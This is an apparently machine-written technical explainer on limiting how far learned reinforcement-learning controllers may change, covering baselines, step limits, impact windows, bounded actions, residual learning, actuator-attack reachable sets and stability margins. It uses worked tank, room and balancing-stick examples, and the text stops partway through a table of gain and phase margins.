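# Safe reinforcement learning with bounded parameter changes and impact windows

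## What does it mean to limit how far a learned controller may change?

A controller, such as a thermostat or cruise control, is a device or program that measures some quantity in a physical or technical system and acts on the system to keep that quantity near a desired value. Engineers have traditionally designed a controller's rule by hand and left it alone once it worked. They can also train the rule by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and adjusts itself to increase that reward. A controller that keeps learning after installation can adapt to ageing equipment and changing conditions, but it can also learn something harmful while connected to real machinery. One precaution is to let it change only within preset limits, to wait after each change until the effects show, and to state beforehand what counts as a bad result.

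Control engineers call the system under control the plant. In *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026) use as their reference plant an air-handling unit that serves six classrooms and an office area in a Canadian college building. Sensors measure the air temperature, and the controller compares it with the desired temperature, called the setpoint. The controller then moves a valve to adjust how much hot water flows through a heating coil. This changes the air temperature and therefore the next reading, which affects the next valve movement. This process is called feedback, and the plant and controller together form a closed loop. The signal sent to the valve at one moment is the action. A setting is any adjustable number inside the controller, such as the setpoint or a gain, which determines how strongly the controller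 responds to an error. The most common industrial controller, the PID controller, has three gains, which multiply the present error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change, respectively.

A policy is the rule that maps what the controller observes to its action. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network whose settings are its weights, which number from a few hundred to many millions. Each gradient step in training adjusts all the weights at once in a direction that should raise the reward. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues distinguish systems that use learning to tune the gains of an existing PID loop, replace the loop's controller, work alongside a controller that plans ahead using a model of the plant, or choose setpoints and schedules at a higher level. In the process industries, many approaches add learning to a PID controller without replacing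 it, according to *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025).

### A tank with a late measurement

A water tank shows most of the difficulties in miniature. Let x be the water level's distance from its target, in centimetres, and let a pump change the level at the rate u. The measurement is one time unit old when it reaches the controller, so the control rule is

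u(t) = −k · x(t−1).

The gain k is the only setting. Its baseline value is 0.5, and a learning algorithm may choose any value between 0.25 and 1.2.

Suppose a sudden inflow lifts the level by 8 cm. The pump does nothing for one time unit because the controller's reading dates from before the surge. With k = 0.5, the level then falls, dips about 0.3 cm below the target and settles. With k = 1.2, the pump draws water off much faster. When the level reaches the target, the controller is still using a reading of 8 cm, so the pump continues at full rate and the level sinks to 5.6 cm below the target before it swings back. The swings shrink by roughly 17% per time unit. They would stop shrinking at k = π/2, about 1.57, which is above every constant gain in the permitted range.

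### Stability and safety

A closed loop is stable, in the sense used here, if small disturbances cause only small excursions and the loop then returns to its resting point. Safety is a different property: the state of the plant must never leave an allowed set. Zahed, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Online Reinforcement Learning for Safe Gain Scheduling in Nonlinear Quadrotor Control*, write it for a small four-rotor aircraft as

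x(0) ∈ X ⇒ x(t) ∈ X for all t ≥ 0,

where x is the aircraft's state and X the set of states that respects its limits on position, speed, tilt and thrust. A set with this property is forward invariant: a trajectory that starts inside stays inside.

The tank shows that stability and safety are different properties. With k = 1.2 the loop is stable, but if a pipe 5 cm below the target must stay under water, the 8 cm surge exposes it. Conversely, a level that kept cycling between 2 cm above and 2 cm below the target would keep the pipe covered but never settle. A designer who wants both properties must therefore require both. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (Cao, Borrelli and Joa, 2025) does this with separate conditions. For safety, the next state must lie in the allowed region. To bring the plant back to rest, a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity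 that is zero at rest and positive elsewhere, must also fall at every step by at least a set share of the fall that a trusted backup controller achieves.

High reward guarantees neither property. *Example When Local Optimal Policies Contain Unstable Control* (2022) gives cases in which a locally optimal policy is unstable for some versions of the plant. The boundary between stable and unstable control depends on the physics of each version, but the training reward is averaged over all of them. A policy's average reward can therefore rise even as its control of a few versions becomes unstable.

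### Actions, named settings and weights

A limit can apply to the action alone. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) considered plants such as data-centre cooling, where temperatures and pressures must stay under thresholds. They placed a "safety layer" after the policy to make the smallest correction that satisfies the limits. Given the policy's proposed action μ(s) in state s, the layer finds the action a that minimises ½‖a − μ(s)‖² while keeping every predicted safety measurement under its threshold. The policy itself can change without restriction, which is also the weakness of this approach. In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) object that such a filter can hide the fact that a policy has forgotten how to behave safely, and that people may not notice until the filter fails.

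A limit can instead apply to a few named settings. Zahed and colleagues let their learning algorithm choose only from a finite library of gain vectors they had approved beforehand, each meant to keep the aircraft inside the allowed set. According to *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (2026), the advantage of this design is that every policy the algorithm can produce is safe, including the poor ones it tries while exploring. An engineer can also spot a strange value in a list of gains, which is hardly possible with a list of weights.

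The most general limit applies to all of a network's weights. Anisimov and colleagues clip each weight after every gradient step to an interval around its value in an approved policy. The interval widths come from a certificate, which is a checkable condition that implies safety under stated assumptions. Cao and colleagues cap the length of each update to the whole weight vector.

Many training methods discourage changes to a controller's parameters without strictly limiting them. Elastic weight consolidation, for instance, subtracts a penalty from the reward as important weights move away from their old values, but a large enough reward outweighs the penalty. Anisimov and colleagues compared this penalty with clipping, which enforces a strict limit, in Frozen Lake, a small grid game with holes in the ice. They trained policies on one layout and adapted them to another. Back on the first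 layout, the adapted policies avoided unsafe moves in an average of 60% of episodes with the penalty, 100% with clipping and 10% with no restraint. In their other game, every method kept its episodes safe. The penalty can therefore work, but it doesn't provide the advance assurance that a limit is meant to give.

### Small changes in weights, large changes in behaviour

In the tank example, raising k by 1% raises the action for a given reading by 1%. A neural network's action does not change in proportion to its weights in this way, for at least two reasons.

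Many policies score the available actions and take the one with the highest score. If two actions score 1.00 and 1.01, raising the lower score by 0.02 reverses the choice, and the plant receives a completely different command. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, 2022) measured how often this happens in deep Q-networks, a standard method of this type, on Atari video games. The preferred action changed in about 10% of states after a single gradient update. When they had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a change of that size would take, the median answer was 1,000. Late in training, when performance no longer improved, the preferred action still changed in about 5% of states per update. The rate dropped sharply when the researchers replaced deep learning with a linear model.

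The closed loop also amplifies small changes. A slightly different action leads to a slightly different state, which in turn changes the next action. If each step enlarges a discrepancy by 1%, a thousand steps enlarge it about 21,000 times. Block, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, trained networks to copy an expert controller of a simulated two-legged walker. The error in copying single actions fell smoothly during training, but the reward over 1,000 steps swung widely, even between consecutive updates. Averaging the weights over recent updates removed most of the swings. The effect also appears in reinforcement learning, where *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (2023) traces the sensitivity of reward to small weight changes back to diverging trajectories. Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, applied many alternative single updates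 to the same trained policy and recorded the total reward after each. With a standard algorithm, the standard deviation of these rewards was about 106 for a simulated four-legged robot and about 799 for the two-legged walker.

Large weight changes can also leave behaviour unchanged. *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration* (2017) gives the example of adding the same constant to every action's score, which changes a weight but not the policy. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning altered nearly all layers of a code-writing language model by similar amounts, yet the first and last quarters of the network had almost no influence on the behaviour under study. A uniform cap on weight changes would needlessly restrict those layers and might still be too loose for the middle ones.

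No universal number can serve as the cap, either, because a weight limit measured on one policy is a poor guide to the limit for another. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026) moved the weights of trained policies in random directions and recorded the distance, relative to the size of the weights, at which half of the altered policies could no longer do their task. They compared PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used gradient method, with evolution strategies, which train by testing randomly altered copies of a network. Policies trained with evolution strategies tolerated about 34 times as much change as PPO policies when balancing a pole, but only 2.7 times as much when driving a car up a hill.

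PPO restrains changes in the policy's behaviour rather than in its weights. It compares the probability that the new policy gives to an action with the probability under the old policy, and removes the incentive to push that ratio far from 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a moderate step in the weights can sharply change the action probabilities. The ratio therefore measures changes in behaviour more directly than the size of the weight change does. But it covers only single decisions, and the imitation experiments show that these may reveal little about a sequence of a thousand decisions.

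### The parts of a change rule

A statement such as "the gain may vary by 20%" omits what the 20% is measured against, how quickly the gain may change, and what happens if the result is bad. A complete change rule has five parts.

- The baseline is the approved value or policy from which the rule measures change.
- The permitted range is the set of values that an action or setting may take at any time.
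- The step limit is the largest change in one update or per unit of time. Without it, a setting could jump from one end of its range to the other.
- The impact window is the declared period after a change in which the operator awaits and judges its effects. If it is too short, a slow fault passes unnoticed and the next change hides its cause.
- The exceedance rule concerns exceedances, events in which a monitored quantity passes its declared limit. It states how often, how far and how long this may happen, and what follows if it happens more. A common consequence is a switch to a fallback controller, a trusted controller that takes over.

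"Impact window" is not a standard term in reinforcement learning. Telecommunications engineers use the term "impact time", and researchers who verify networks use "observation window". Control theory has "dwell time", the minimum time a setting must be kept before the next change, which Zahed and colleagues use to prevent overly fast switching between gains. A dwell time is often as long as an impact window, but it delays the next change whether or not anyone examines the results.

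Pinterest runs a system that comes close to a full change rule. Zhou, Loh and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Controller Parameters in the Auto-Bidding System at Pinterest*, describe PID controllers that adjust advertisers' bids every few seconds so that each campaign spends its budget as planned. Once a day, a learned policy sets two of the gains to 1−α, 1 or 1+α times their standard production values and leaves the third alone, which gives nine possible combinations. With α = 0.2, the paper's example, each of the two gains stays within 20% of its standard value. The gains then stay constant for 24 hours, and the choice is evaluated on that day's spending and clicks. After the system's release, the company kept a small share of traffic on the standard gains for comparison. The comparison matters because advertising markets shift from day to day, so a bad day after a change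 may have another cause.

Zhou and colleagues set no separate limit on the size of each step, so a gain can rise overnight from 0.8 to 1.2 times its baseline, an increase of 50%. They also name no threshold for returning a campaign to the standard gains. These omissions may be acceptable in advertising, where a poor choice of gains costs some money for a day. In a seven-day trial, the system lowered the cost per click by 0.25% with revenue roughly unchanged. A controller for a chemical reactor would need both a step limit and a threshold for returning to the standard gains.

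### Fixed and moving reference points

The choice of baseline determines whether the other limits hold over time. Suppose a rule allows each update to raise a gain by at most 5% of its latest value. Twenty successive 5% rises would multiply the gain by 1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.65. In the tank, k would start at 0.5, leave the permitted range at the eighteenth rise and pass the stability boundary of 1.57 at the twenty-fourth, yet the log would show no violation of the rule because each update obeyed it.

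*Cross-Platform Learnable Fuzzy Gain-Scheduled Proportional-Integral-Derivative Controller Tuning* (2025) describes robot controllers in which a learned policy changes the gains at each step by up to 20% of their current values. Ten upward steps would multiply a gain by 6.2, and the update formula by itself does not limit the total change. Alternating equal percentage rises and falls also shifts the gain. A 20% rise followed by a 20% fall leaves 96% of the original gain, and ten such pairs leave about two thirds. At Pinterest, the multipliers always apply to the same production gains, so a gain is still within 20% of its baseline after a year of daily changes.

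PPO also has a moving reference. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that PPO stores the current weights as the "old" policy before each round of learning and measures that round's changes from there. This suits training, where the aim is to move far from a poor starting point in manageable steps, but it doesn't limit how far the controller can move from a policy that somebody once approved. The clipping used by Anisimov and colleagues does set such a limit, because the centre of each interval never moves.

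A moving reference is defensible when every new reference point must pass the same fixed test. Cao and colleagues measure each update from the latest weights, but accept it only if the new policy meets the original safety conditions on a set of test scenarios. The argument is by induction: the first policy is safe and each accepted update preserves safety, so all later policies are safe. Its strength depends on how well the scenarios cover the conditions the plant will encounter. A limit on step size alone doesn't test whether each new policy is safe, so it can't support this argument.

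### A complete rule for the tank

The following values, chosen for illustration, complete the tank's change rule.

| Part | Value for the tank |
|---|---|
| Baseline | k = 0.5, which only a person may alter |
| Permitted range | 0.25 ≤ k ≤ 1.2 |
| Step limit | at most 0.1 up or down per update |
| Impact window | 20 time units after each update; k stays constant meanwhile |
| Exceedance rule | the level may be more than 5 cm from target once per window, for at most 2 time units and never beyond 9 cm; otherwise the fallback controller restores k = 0.5 at once and learning stops until a person restarts it |

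The window is 20 time units long because the slowest loop in the range (k = 1.2) takes about that long for its swings to shrink to 2% of their original size. With the step limit, the gain takes at least seven updates to climb from 0.5 to 1.2, so the operator has six full windows in which to stop the climb.

Every constant gain in the permitted range is stable, but some break the rule when the surge is 8 cm. At k = 0.5 the level is more than 5 cm too high for 1.75 time units, which is within the rule. At k = 0.25 the response is weaker and the exceedance lasts 2.5 time units, which is too long. At k = 1.2 the first exceedance is short, but the level then falls to 5.6 cm below the target, and this second exceedance breaks the rule. Only gains from about 0.38 to 1.12 pass, whereas with a 6 cm surge every gain in the permitted range would. An engineer could narrow the range until every gain in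 it passes with the 8 cm surge, but the learning algorithm would then have less room to improve. How large a surge to plan for is a judgement about the tank and its surroundings, and can't be determined from the controller's properties.

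## What does a limit on the controller's output guarantee?

The simplest entry in a change rule is a permitted range for the action. Every physical actuator already has such a range (a valve, for example, can't open past fully open), and engineers can set a narrower one in software. Enforcing the limit requires no knowledge of the policy, so it applies equally to a network with ten weights and to one with ten million. How much safety the limit provides depends heavily on the plant.

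### The same limit on three plants

Here x is the state of the plant, u is the action and x⁺ is the state one step later. In each example below, the action must satisfy |u| ≤ 1.

A heated room loses a fifth of its temperature difference from outdoors in each step, and a heating and cooling unit can add or remove up to one degree:

x⁺ = 0.8x + u.

If |x| is at most 5, then |x⁺| is at most 0.8 × 5 + 1 = 5. A room that starts within 5 degrees of the outdoor temperature therefore stays within 5 degrees under any policy, including an untrained one. If the difference starts above 5, the excess shrinks by at least a fifth per step. The bound of 5 cannot be lowered, because always choosing u = 1 drives the difference up towards 5.

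The water tank, here without its measurement delay, loses nothing between steps:

x⁺ = x + u.

Because actions accumulate, a constant action of 1 raises the level by 100 in 100 steps, and a constant action of 0.01 does the same in 10,000 steps. A tighter limit slows the drift but can't stop it. A good policy can still bring the level back from any height, at one unit per step.

A stick balanced upright leans further by itself. As a crude model, let the lean grow by 20% per step:

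x⁺ = 1.2x + u.

At x = 5, the lean would grow to 6 in the next step without control, and the strongest opposing action only brings it back to 5. Beyond that point, the distance from 5 grows by at least 20% per step, so no policy can recover the stick. A policy that always chooses u = 1 passes this point in four steps, as the lean goes from 0 to 1, 2.2, 3.64 and then 5.37. If gusts of wind can add up to 0.3 to the lean at each step, the worst next state after the strongest opposing action is 1.2x − 1 + 0.3, which is larger than x when x exceeds 3.5. Even the best policy can then hold the stick only within 3.5, and a fallback controller would have to take over before the lean reaches that limit.

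The table compares two limits, with a disturbance of up to 0.3 acting on all three plants. The middle columns give the largest state the worst policy can cause starting from zero, and the right-hand columns give the largest range within which the best policy can hold the state.

| Plant | Worst policy, limit 1 | Worst policy, limit 0.5 | Best policy, limit 1 | Best policy, limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
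| Room (0.8) | 6.5 | 4 | any range | any range |
| Tank (1) | no bound | no bound | any range | any range |
| Stick (1.2) | no bound | no bound | 3.5 | 1 |

Halving the limit makes the room safer but makes the stick harder to keep upright. The guarantee depends on the plant as much as on the limit, so an engineer who tightens the limit on an unstable plant for safety may be removing output that a good controller needs.

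### Bounded inputs and bounded states

A system is bounded-input bounded-output (BIBO) stable if every bounded input produces a bounded output. Teel, Georgiou and colleagues (2011), in *Input–Output Stability*, express stability through a gain function γ, which is continuous, never decreases and is zero at zero. They call a system stable if

‖y‖ ≤ γ(‖u‖)

for the input u and output y up to every moment. The bars denote the size of a whole signal, such as its largest absolute value over time. If γ simply multiplies by a constant, the system has finite gain. The room has a gain of 5, because an action of 1 adds 1 to the next state, 0.8 to the one after it, then 0.64 and so on, and these contributions sum to 5.

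For a linear plant, the test uses the eigenvalues, which determine how each component of the plant's motion grows or decays without input. They must all have negative real parts in a continuous-time model, or magnitudes below 1 in a model that advances in steps. The three plants above each have one eigenvalue (0.8, 1 and 1.2), so only the room, with 0.8, passes.

These gain estimates usually assume that the plant starts at rest. Input-to-state stability, a concept developed by the mathematician Eduardo Sontag, includes the starting state. As defined by Sontag, in *Input to State Stability and Related Notions*, it requires that

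|x(t)| ≤ β(|x(0)|, t) + γ(‖u‖)

for every starting state and every bounded input. The term β grows with the initial distance from rest and fades to zero over time, while γ gives the lasting effect of the largest input. For the room, the estimate after k steps is 0.8ᵏ|x(0)| + 5 max|u|. A room that starts 20 degrees away is therefore within about 7.2 degrees after ten steps, whatever the policy has done in the meantime.

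Engineers usually establish this property with a Lyapunov function V, for which they must show that

dV/dt ≤ −α(|x|) + γ(|u|),

where α, like γ, is zero at zero and grows without limit. The plant drains energy at a rate that increases with its distance from rest, and the input can add energy only at a limited rate. Far enough out, the drain wins. A system is input-to-state stable exactly when such a V exists.

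Limiting the controller's output may not bound the state of a nonlinear plant, even if the plant settles when left alone. Sontag's example is dx/dt = −arctan(x) + u. With u = 0 the state returns to zero from anywhere, but the restoring term never exceeds π/2, about 1.57, so a larger constant input, such as 2, pushes the state upwards indefinitely. Limits below 1.57 do keep the state bounded, but the bound grows quickly as the limit rises. If the state starts at zero, it stays within tan(1) ≈ 1.56 when |u| ≤ 1, but can approach 14.1 when |u| ≤ 1.5. An engineer who tested this plant at a limit of 1 and extrapolated in proportion would expect a bound of about 2.3 at a limit of 1.5.

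Sontag also describes a robot arm that rotates and extends under a standard tracking controller. The arm settles at any constant setpoints for angle and length, but some bounded setpoints that vary over time excite a resonance in which the motion grows without limit. Many learned policies choose setpoints for an existing controller. Restricting those setpoints to a permitted range is not enough by itself to keep the motion bounded, even when every fixed setpoint in the range is harmless.

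### The small-gain theorem

In a closed loop the action depends on the state, whereas the definitions so far treat it as an outside signal. Zames (1966) proved in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one* that a closed loop is bounded if the gain around it is less than one.

Let the plant have gain γ₁ from action to state and the policy gain γ₂ from state to action, and let a disturbance d add to the action. Then

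‖x‖ ≤ γ₁(‖u‖ + ‖d‖) and ‖u‖ ≤ γ₂‖x‖.

Substituting the bound on u into the bound on x gives ‖x‖ ≤ γ₁γ₂‖x‖ + γ₁‖d‖, and if γ₁γ₂ < 1 this rearranges to

‖x‖ ≤ γ₁‖d‖ / (1 − γ₁γ₂).

A signal shrinks each time it travels round the loop, so the repeated effects of a disturbance add up to a finite total. The theorem assumes that both gains are finite and that the loop's equations have a solution for every disturbance. It doesn't assume that the plant or policy is linear or constant over time, so it can cover a policy that is still learning, as long as the gain bound holds throughout.

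The room has γ₁ = 5, so the theorem covers any policy whose action never exceeds L|x| in size, with L below 0.2. At L = 0.1, the state stays within 10 times the largest disturbance. The theorem is conservative: with the rule u = −kx, the room is stable for every k between −0.2 and 1.8, but the theorem covers only k between −0.2 and 0.2. The limit L restricts the size of an action but not its direction, so the theorem does not distinguish a policy that corrects an error from one that enlarges it.

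A neural network may also give a nonzero action when the state is zero, and then no bound of the form L|x| holds near zero. Jiang, Teel and Praly (1994) generalised the theorem to nonlinear gains and to bounds that include a constant offset. A policy capped at 1 satisfies such a bound whatever its weights, because |u| ≤ 0·|x| + 1 always holds. Here the gain is zero and the offset is 1. If the plant has a finite gain γ₁, the loop gain is also zero and the state stays within γ₁ × 1, which is the 5 found earlier for the room. The argument doesn't apply to the tank and the stick, because they have no finite gain.

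### What bounded actions cannot stabilise

No amount of training would let a capped policy recover the stick from a lean of more than 5. *A general result on the stabilization of linear systems using bounded controls* (Sussmann, Sontag and Yang, 1994) proves that a bounded controller can bring a continuous-time linear plant to rest from every starting state if and only if no eigenvalue of the plant has a positive real part and an unlimited controller could stabilise it. The paper gives two ways to construct such a controller. One has the form of a neural network with a single hidden layer, so a small network can be enough for these plants.

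The tank meets the conditions, unlike the stick. But even in a system that meets them, capping an existing linear controller's output can still fail. For example, if the action sets the rate of change of acceleration, so that three integrations separate it from position, every capped linear controller fails from some starting states.

For an unstable plant, then, a designer can promise safety only within a bounded region. *Stability Enhancement in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Control Lyapunov Function* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) constructs such a region for learned controllers and tests the method on satellite attitude control. The method finds the set of states in which at least one permitted action makes a Lyapunov function V fall at a required rate. Inside that set, it chooses a region V < V₀, which the state can't leave as long as V keeps falling. For the stick, with V =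 x², the set is at most |x| < 5, and it shrinks as the required rate rises.

At each moment, Chen and colleagues' controller picks the action closest to a reference action, subject to the actuator limits and the condition on V. A slack variable lets the controller violate the condition on V at a high penalty, but the actuator limits have no slack. If no permitted action makes V fall fast enough, the controller stays within its limits and V may rise. Chen and colleagues prove that the state stays in the safe region for an idealised plant without disturbances. On a real plant the region would have to be smaller, just as gusts reduced the stick's range from 5 to 3.5.

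### Bounded corrections to a trusted controller

A policy that controls the stick on its own needs nearly the whole action range to recover from a large lean, but with that range it can also topple the stick in four steps. Residual learning avoids this conflict by having a trusted base controller stabilise the plant while the learned policy adds a correction, called the residual, to the controller's output.

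The idea began as a way to learn faster. *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (2018) combined a hand-engineered controller with a learned policy to insert a block between two standing blocks. The policy learned to cope with variations in the blocks' orientation. *Residual Policy Learning* reports that its method substantially improved on hand-designed and planning-based controllers, and that it needed far less data than learning from scratch to reach the same performance.

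A bound on the correction turns the method into a safety measure. Give the stick a base controller u = −0.7x and let the policy add a correction r with |r| ≤ 0.2. The loop becomes

x⁺ = 1.2x − 0.7x + r = 0.5x + r,

which is a stable plant with a gain of 2. The lean stays within 0.4 if it starts there, whatever the policy does. The total action never exceeds 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.48, so the actuator has strength to spare. In effect the base controller has replaced a plant for which the output limit guaranteed nothing with one for which it guarantees a great deal.

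*Adaptive control of a mechatronic system using constrained residual reinforcement learning* (2021) ties the size of the correction to the base controller's output. Its successor, *Optimizing Cascaded Control of Mechatronic Systems through Constrained Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2023), gives the formulas for this relative bound and for the fixed, or absolute, alternative:

- absolute: u = u_base + β · π
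- relative: u = u_base · (1 + β · π)

Here π is the learned policy's output, scaled between −1 and 1, and β sets how much it may contribute. With β = 0.2 and a relative bound, the policy can strengthen or weaken the base command by up to 20% but can't reverse it.

The 2021 study uses Lyapunov theory to prove that a broad class of mechatronic systems remains stable under such corrections. The stick example shows why a relative bound helps such a proof. The base gain of 0.7 can vary between 0.56 and 0.84, so each step multiplies the lean by a number between 0.36 and 0.64. The Lyapunov function V = x² therefore falls to at most 41% of its previous value at every step, and the stick returns to upright even under a bad policy. With the absolute bound, the stick may keep wandering anywhere within 0.4 of upright, because the policy can still push it when it is upright.

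The researchers tested both bounds on a slider-crank, the mechanism that links rotation and straight-line motion in a piston engine. They varied the limits and compared safety during learning with performance afterwards. For the same loss of performance during exploration, the relative bound gave a larger improvement after learning. But under this bound, the correction is zero whenever the base controller's output is zero, so the policy can't supply an action that the base controller has missed entirely.

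If the actuator has a limit, it also matters whether the software applies the policy's correction before or after the cap. Suppose the software caps the stick's base command at 1 and the policy then weakens it by 20%. The opposing action is then at most 0.8, and the point of no return moves from 5 to 4. If the software applies the correction before the cap, a lean of 4.9 produces a base command of 3.43. The policy weakens this to 2.74, which is still above the cap, so the actuator delivers its full 1.

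The 2023 study treats the policy during training as a disturbance that the base controller must suppress. But a base controller that suppresses everything also cancels useful corrections, and the policy learns only that its actions have no effect. The researchers used a simulated drivetrain in which two motors drive one load, with a cascade of controllers that each set the target for the next. One policy trained to correct all levels with β = 0.2 reduced the average speed error on a test drive by 14.7% over 20 training runs. Separate policies trained at the same time reduced it by 0.5%, because each kept changing the conditions under which the others learned. Training them one after another increased the reduction to 10.9%. A larger β could bring more improvement but worse performance during training. The stability analysis covers only linear systems, and the researchers call its design principles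 "still far from practical".

Researchers have since tried to derive the bound from a certificate instead of choosing it by trial. *Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation* (2026) starts from a robot arm whose base controller plans ahead with a model and estimates outside forces. The planner's optimal cost serves as the Lyapunov function V. In outline, the change in V per step is at most

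−c|x|² + L|r|,

where c measures how strongly the base controller reduces the cost and L how strongly a correction r can increase it. The cost falls whenever |x|² is greater than L|r|/c. To halve the distance at which this happens, a designer must therefore cut the permitted correction to a quarter. The study uses its certificate to set a strict limit on the policy's action. But the proof needs a region in which V behaves as required, and for an arm with six joints the authors found it intractable to construct one, so they assumed that it exists. They accordingly describe the guarantee as conditional.

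*Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems* (Cirrincione and Fagiolini, 2026) learns the certificate V itself. The method adds bounded torque corrections to a classical adaptive controller for mechanical systems such as robot arms. V is positive away from rest by construction, whatever the training produces. Training can still fail to make V decrease, so a filter enforces the decrease, and a second network estimates the forces that the model omits. The proof gives exponential stability if the filter is exact, and otherwise a margin that depends on the second network's error. Engineers who rely on that margin therefore need a trustworthy bound on the error.

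The base controller can itself be a trained network. *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* (2026) uses a frozen learned policy as the stabilising controller and adds a bounded correction that adapts during operation. The method adjusts the correction's authority according to current performance. Every bound in this family depends on the quality of the base controller, and although freezing the policy keeps the correction from damaging it, freezing doesn't prove that the policy was stabilising.

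### Faulty and compromised policies

The bound for the room holds for any sequence of actions within the limit, whether they come from a half-trained network, a software fault or an intruder. Safety and security engineers can therefore use the same calculation. Both need the reachable set, which contains every state that some sequence of permitted actions can produce.

Kafash, Giraldo and colleagues (2017), in *Constraining Attacker Capabilities Through Actuator Saturation*, compute an outer bound on this set for linear plants. The exact set is intractable, so they enclose it in an ellipsoid, the many-dimensional version of an ellipse. Let V(x) = xᵀPx, where the matrix P determines the ellipsoid's shape, and let γᵢ be the square of the limit on actuator i. They look for a P and a number a between 0 and 1 such that

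V(x⁺) ≤ a · V(x) + (1 − a) · Σ uᵢ²/γᵢ

for all states and actions. Each term in the sum is at most 1, so with m actuators the sum is at most m. If V(x) ≤ m, it follows that V(x⁺) ≤ am + (1 − a)m = m, and the state never leaves the ellipsoid V ≤ m. For each value of a, a standard optimisation program finds the smallest such ellipsoid, and the researchers repeat the search over a range of values. For the room the best choice is a = 0.8 with P = 0.04. The condition 0.04x² ≤ 1 then gives |x| ≤ 5, exactly as before.

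A designer can also run the calculation in reverse, naming the dangerous states and finding the widest artificial limits that keep the ellipsoid clear of them. If a difference of 3 degrees would be dangerous in the room, the limit must fall from 1 to 0.6. Kafash and colleagues give an example with two actuators, whose physical limits are about 2.83 and 3.16. Reducing these to 2.75 and 2.27 excludes one dangerous region, but excluding a second as well requires limits of 1.33 and 0.87. To check how tightly the ellipsoid bounds the reachable states, they simulated 10,000 trajectories under a third set of limits, and the states reached nearly filled it.

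The larger example is a platoon of three vehicles that travel at 60 km/h with a gap of one metre. Each has a cruise control that uses its own distance sensors, and a secondary controller that adds commands based on wireless messages. The secondary controller was initially limited to changing each vehicle's acceleration by 0.9 to 1.1 m/s². At these limits, false commands injected after 25 seconds caused two simulated vehicles to collide. The method reduced the limits to between 0.17 and 0.22 m/s², and the vehicles did not collide under the same attack. With the lower limits, however, the platoon took longer to reach its intended speed when there was no attack.

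The platoon has the same structure as residual learning, with a bounded, untrusted signal added to a trusted loop. The bound therefore depends on the sensor-based cruise control continuing to work. Without it, a small lasting difference in acceleration between two vehicles would produce a lasting difference in speed, and the gap would drift like the level in the tank. Any nonzero limit would then eventually permit a collision. The software also has to enforce the limit at the actuator, or at least beyond the reach of whatever might fail, because the threat model includes an intruder who replaces commands on their way from the controller to the actuator. A limit inside the controller would not restrict those replacement commands.

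Kafash and colleagues note that if the plant is unstable by itself, the reachable set is unbounded whatever nonzero limits are chosen. A trusted controller must then counteract the untrusted signal, and the controller's strength becomes the limiting factor. *Actuation attacks on constrained linear systems* (2019) derives a size for the untrusted signal beyond which no controller can guarantee that the plant will respect its constraints indefinitely. This size depends on the constraints and on the plant's spectral radius, which is the largest magnitude among its eigenvalues. In the stick example, if the trusted controller has a limit of 1 and must act before it knows the untrusted signal, it can keep the stick from falling only if that signal stays within 5/6, so an untrusted component can defeat the controller even when it is somewhat weaker.

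*Enforcing Safety under Actuator Attacks through Input Filtering* (2021) places a dynamic filter between the controller and the plant and computes the reachable set of the two together. This set settles to a finite limit if both the filter and the plant are stable. The filter gives the designer more to adjust than a cap does, because its output depends on past commands as well as the present one. A smoothing filter, for instance, also restricts how fast the action can change.

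## Do gain and phase margins hold for a learned policy?

The calculations for the room, the tank and the stick treated the plant as exactly known. In practice pumps wear, sensors slow down and models leave things out, so engineers also measure how far a stable loop is from instability. They use a stability margin, which is the amount the loop's gain, phase or delay can change before the loop becomes unstable. Engineers have long used margins to choose a permitted range for a gain. The method comes from the theory of linear systems, in which doubling every input doubles every output, and neural networks generally don't behave that way.

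### Three margins for the tank

In the tank with delayed measurement, the controller applies u(t) = −k · x(t−1). It multiplies a sine wave with a frequency of ω radians per time unit by k and reverses its sign, so that the action opposes the error. The action accumulates in the level, which divides the wave's size by ω and makes it lag by a quarter of a cycle, or 90°. The one-unit measurement delay adds a lag of ω radians, or 57.3° · ω. After one trip around the loop, the wave is therefore k/ω times as large and lags by 90° + 57.3° · ω. If the lag reaches 180°, the correction arrives half a cycle late and reinforces the swing it should oppose.

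- Gain margin: the lag reaches 180° at ω = π/2, where each trip multiplies the wave by 2k/π. The gain can therefore grow by a factor of π/(2k) before the swings stop shrinking.
- Phase margin: at ω = k the wave returns at its original size. The lag there is 90° + 57.3° · k, which is 90° − 57.3° · k short of 180°.
- Delay margin: at the same frequency, each further time unit of delay adds 57.3° · k of lag. The loop tolerates π/(2k) − 1 further time units.

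Engineers usually state gain margins in decibels, which are 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the factor, so 6 dB is roughly a doubling.

| Gain k | Gain margin | Phase margin | Delay margin (time units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6.28 (16.0 dB) | 76° | 5.28 |
| 0.5 | 3.14 (9.9 dB) | 61° | 2.14 |
| 0.785 | 2.00 (6.0 dB) | 45° | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 1.31 (2.3 dB) | 21° | 0.31 |

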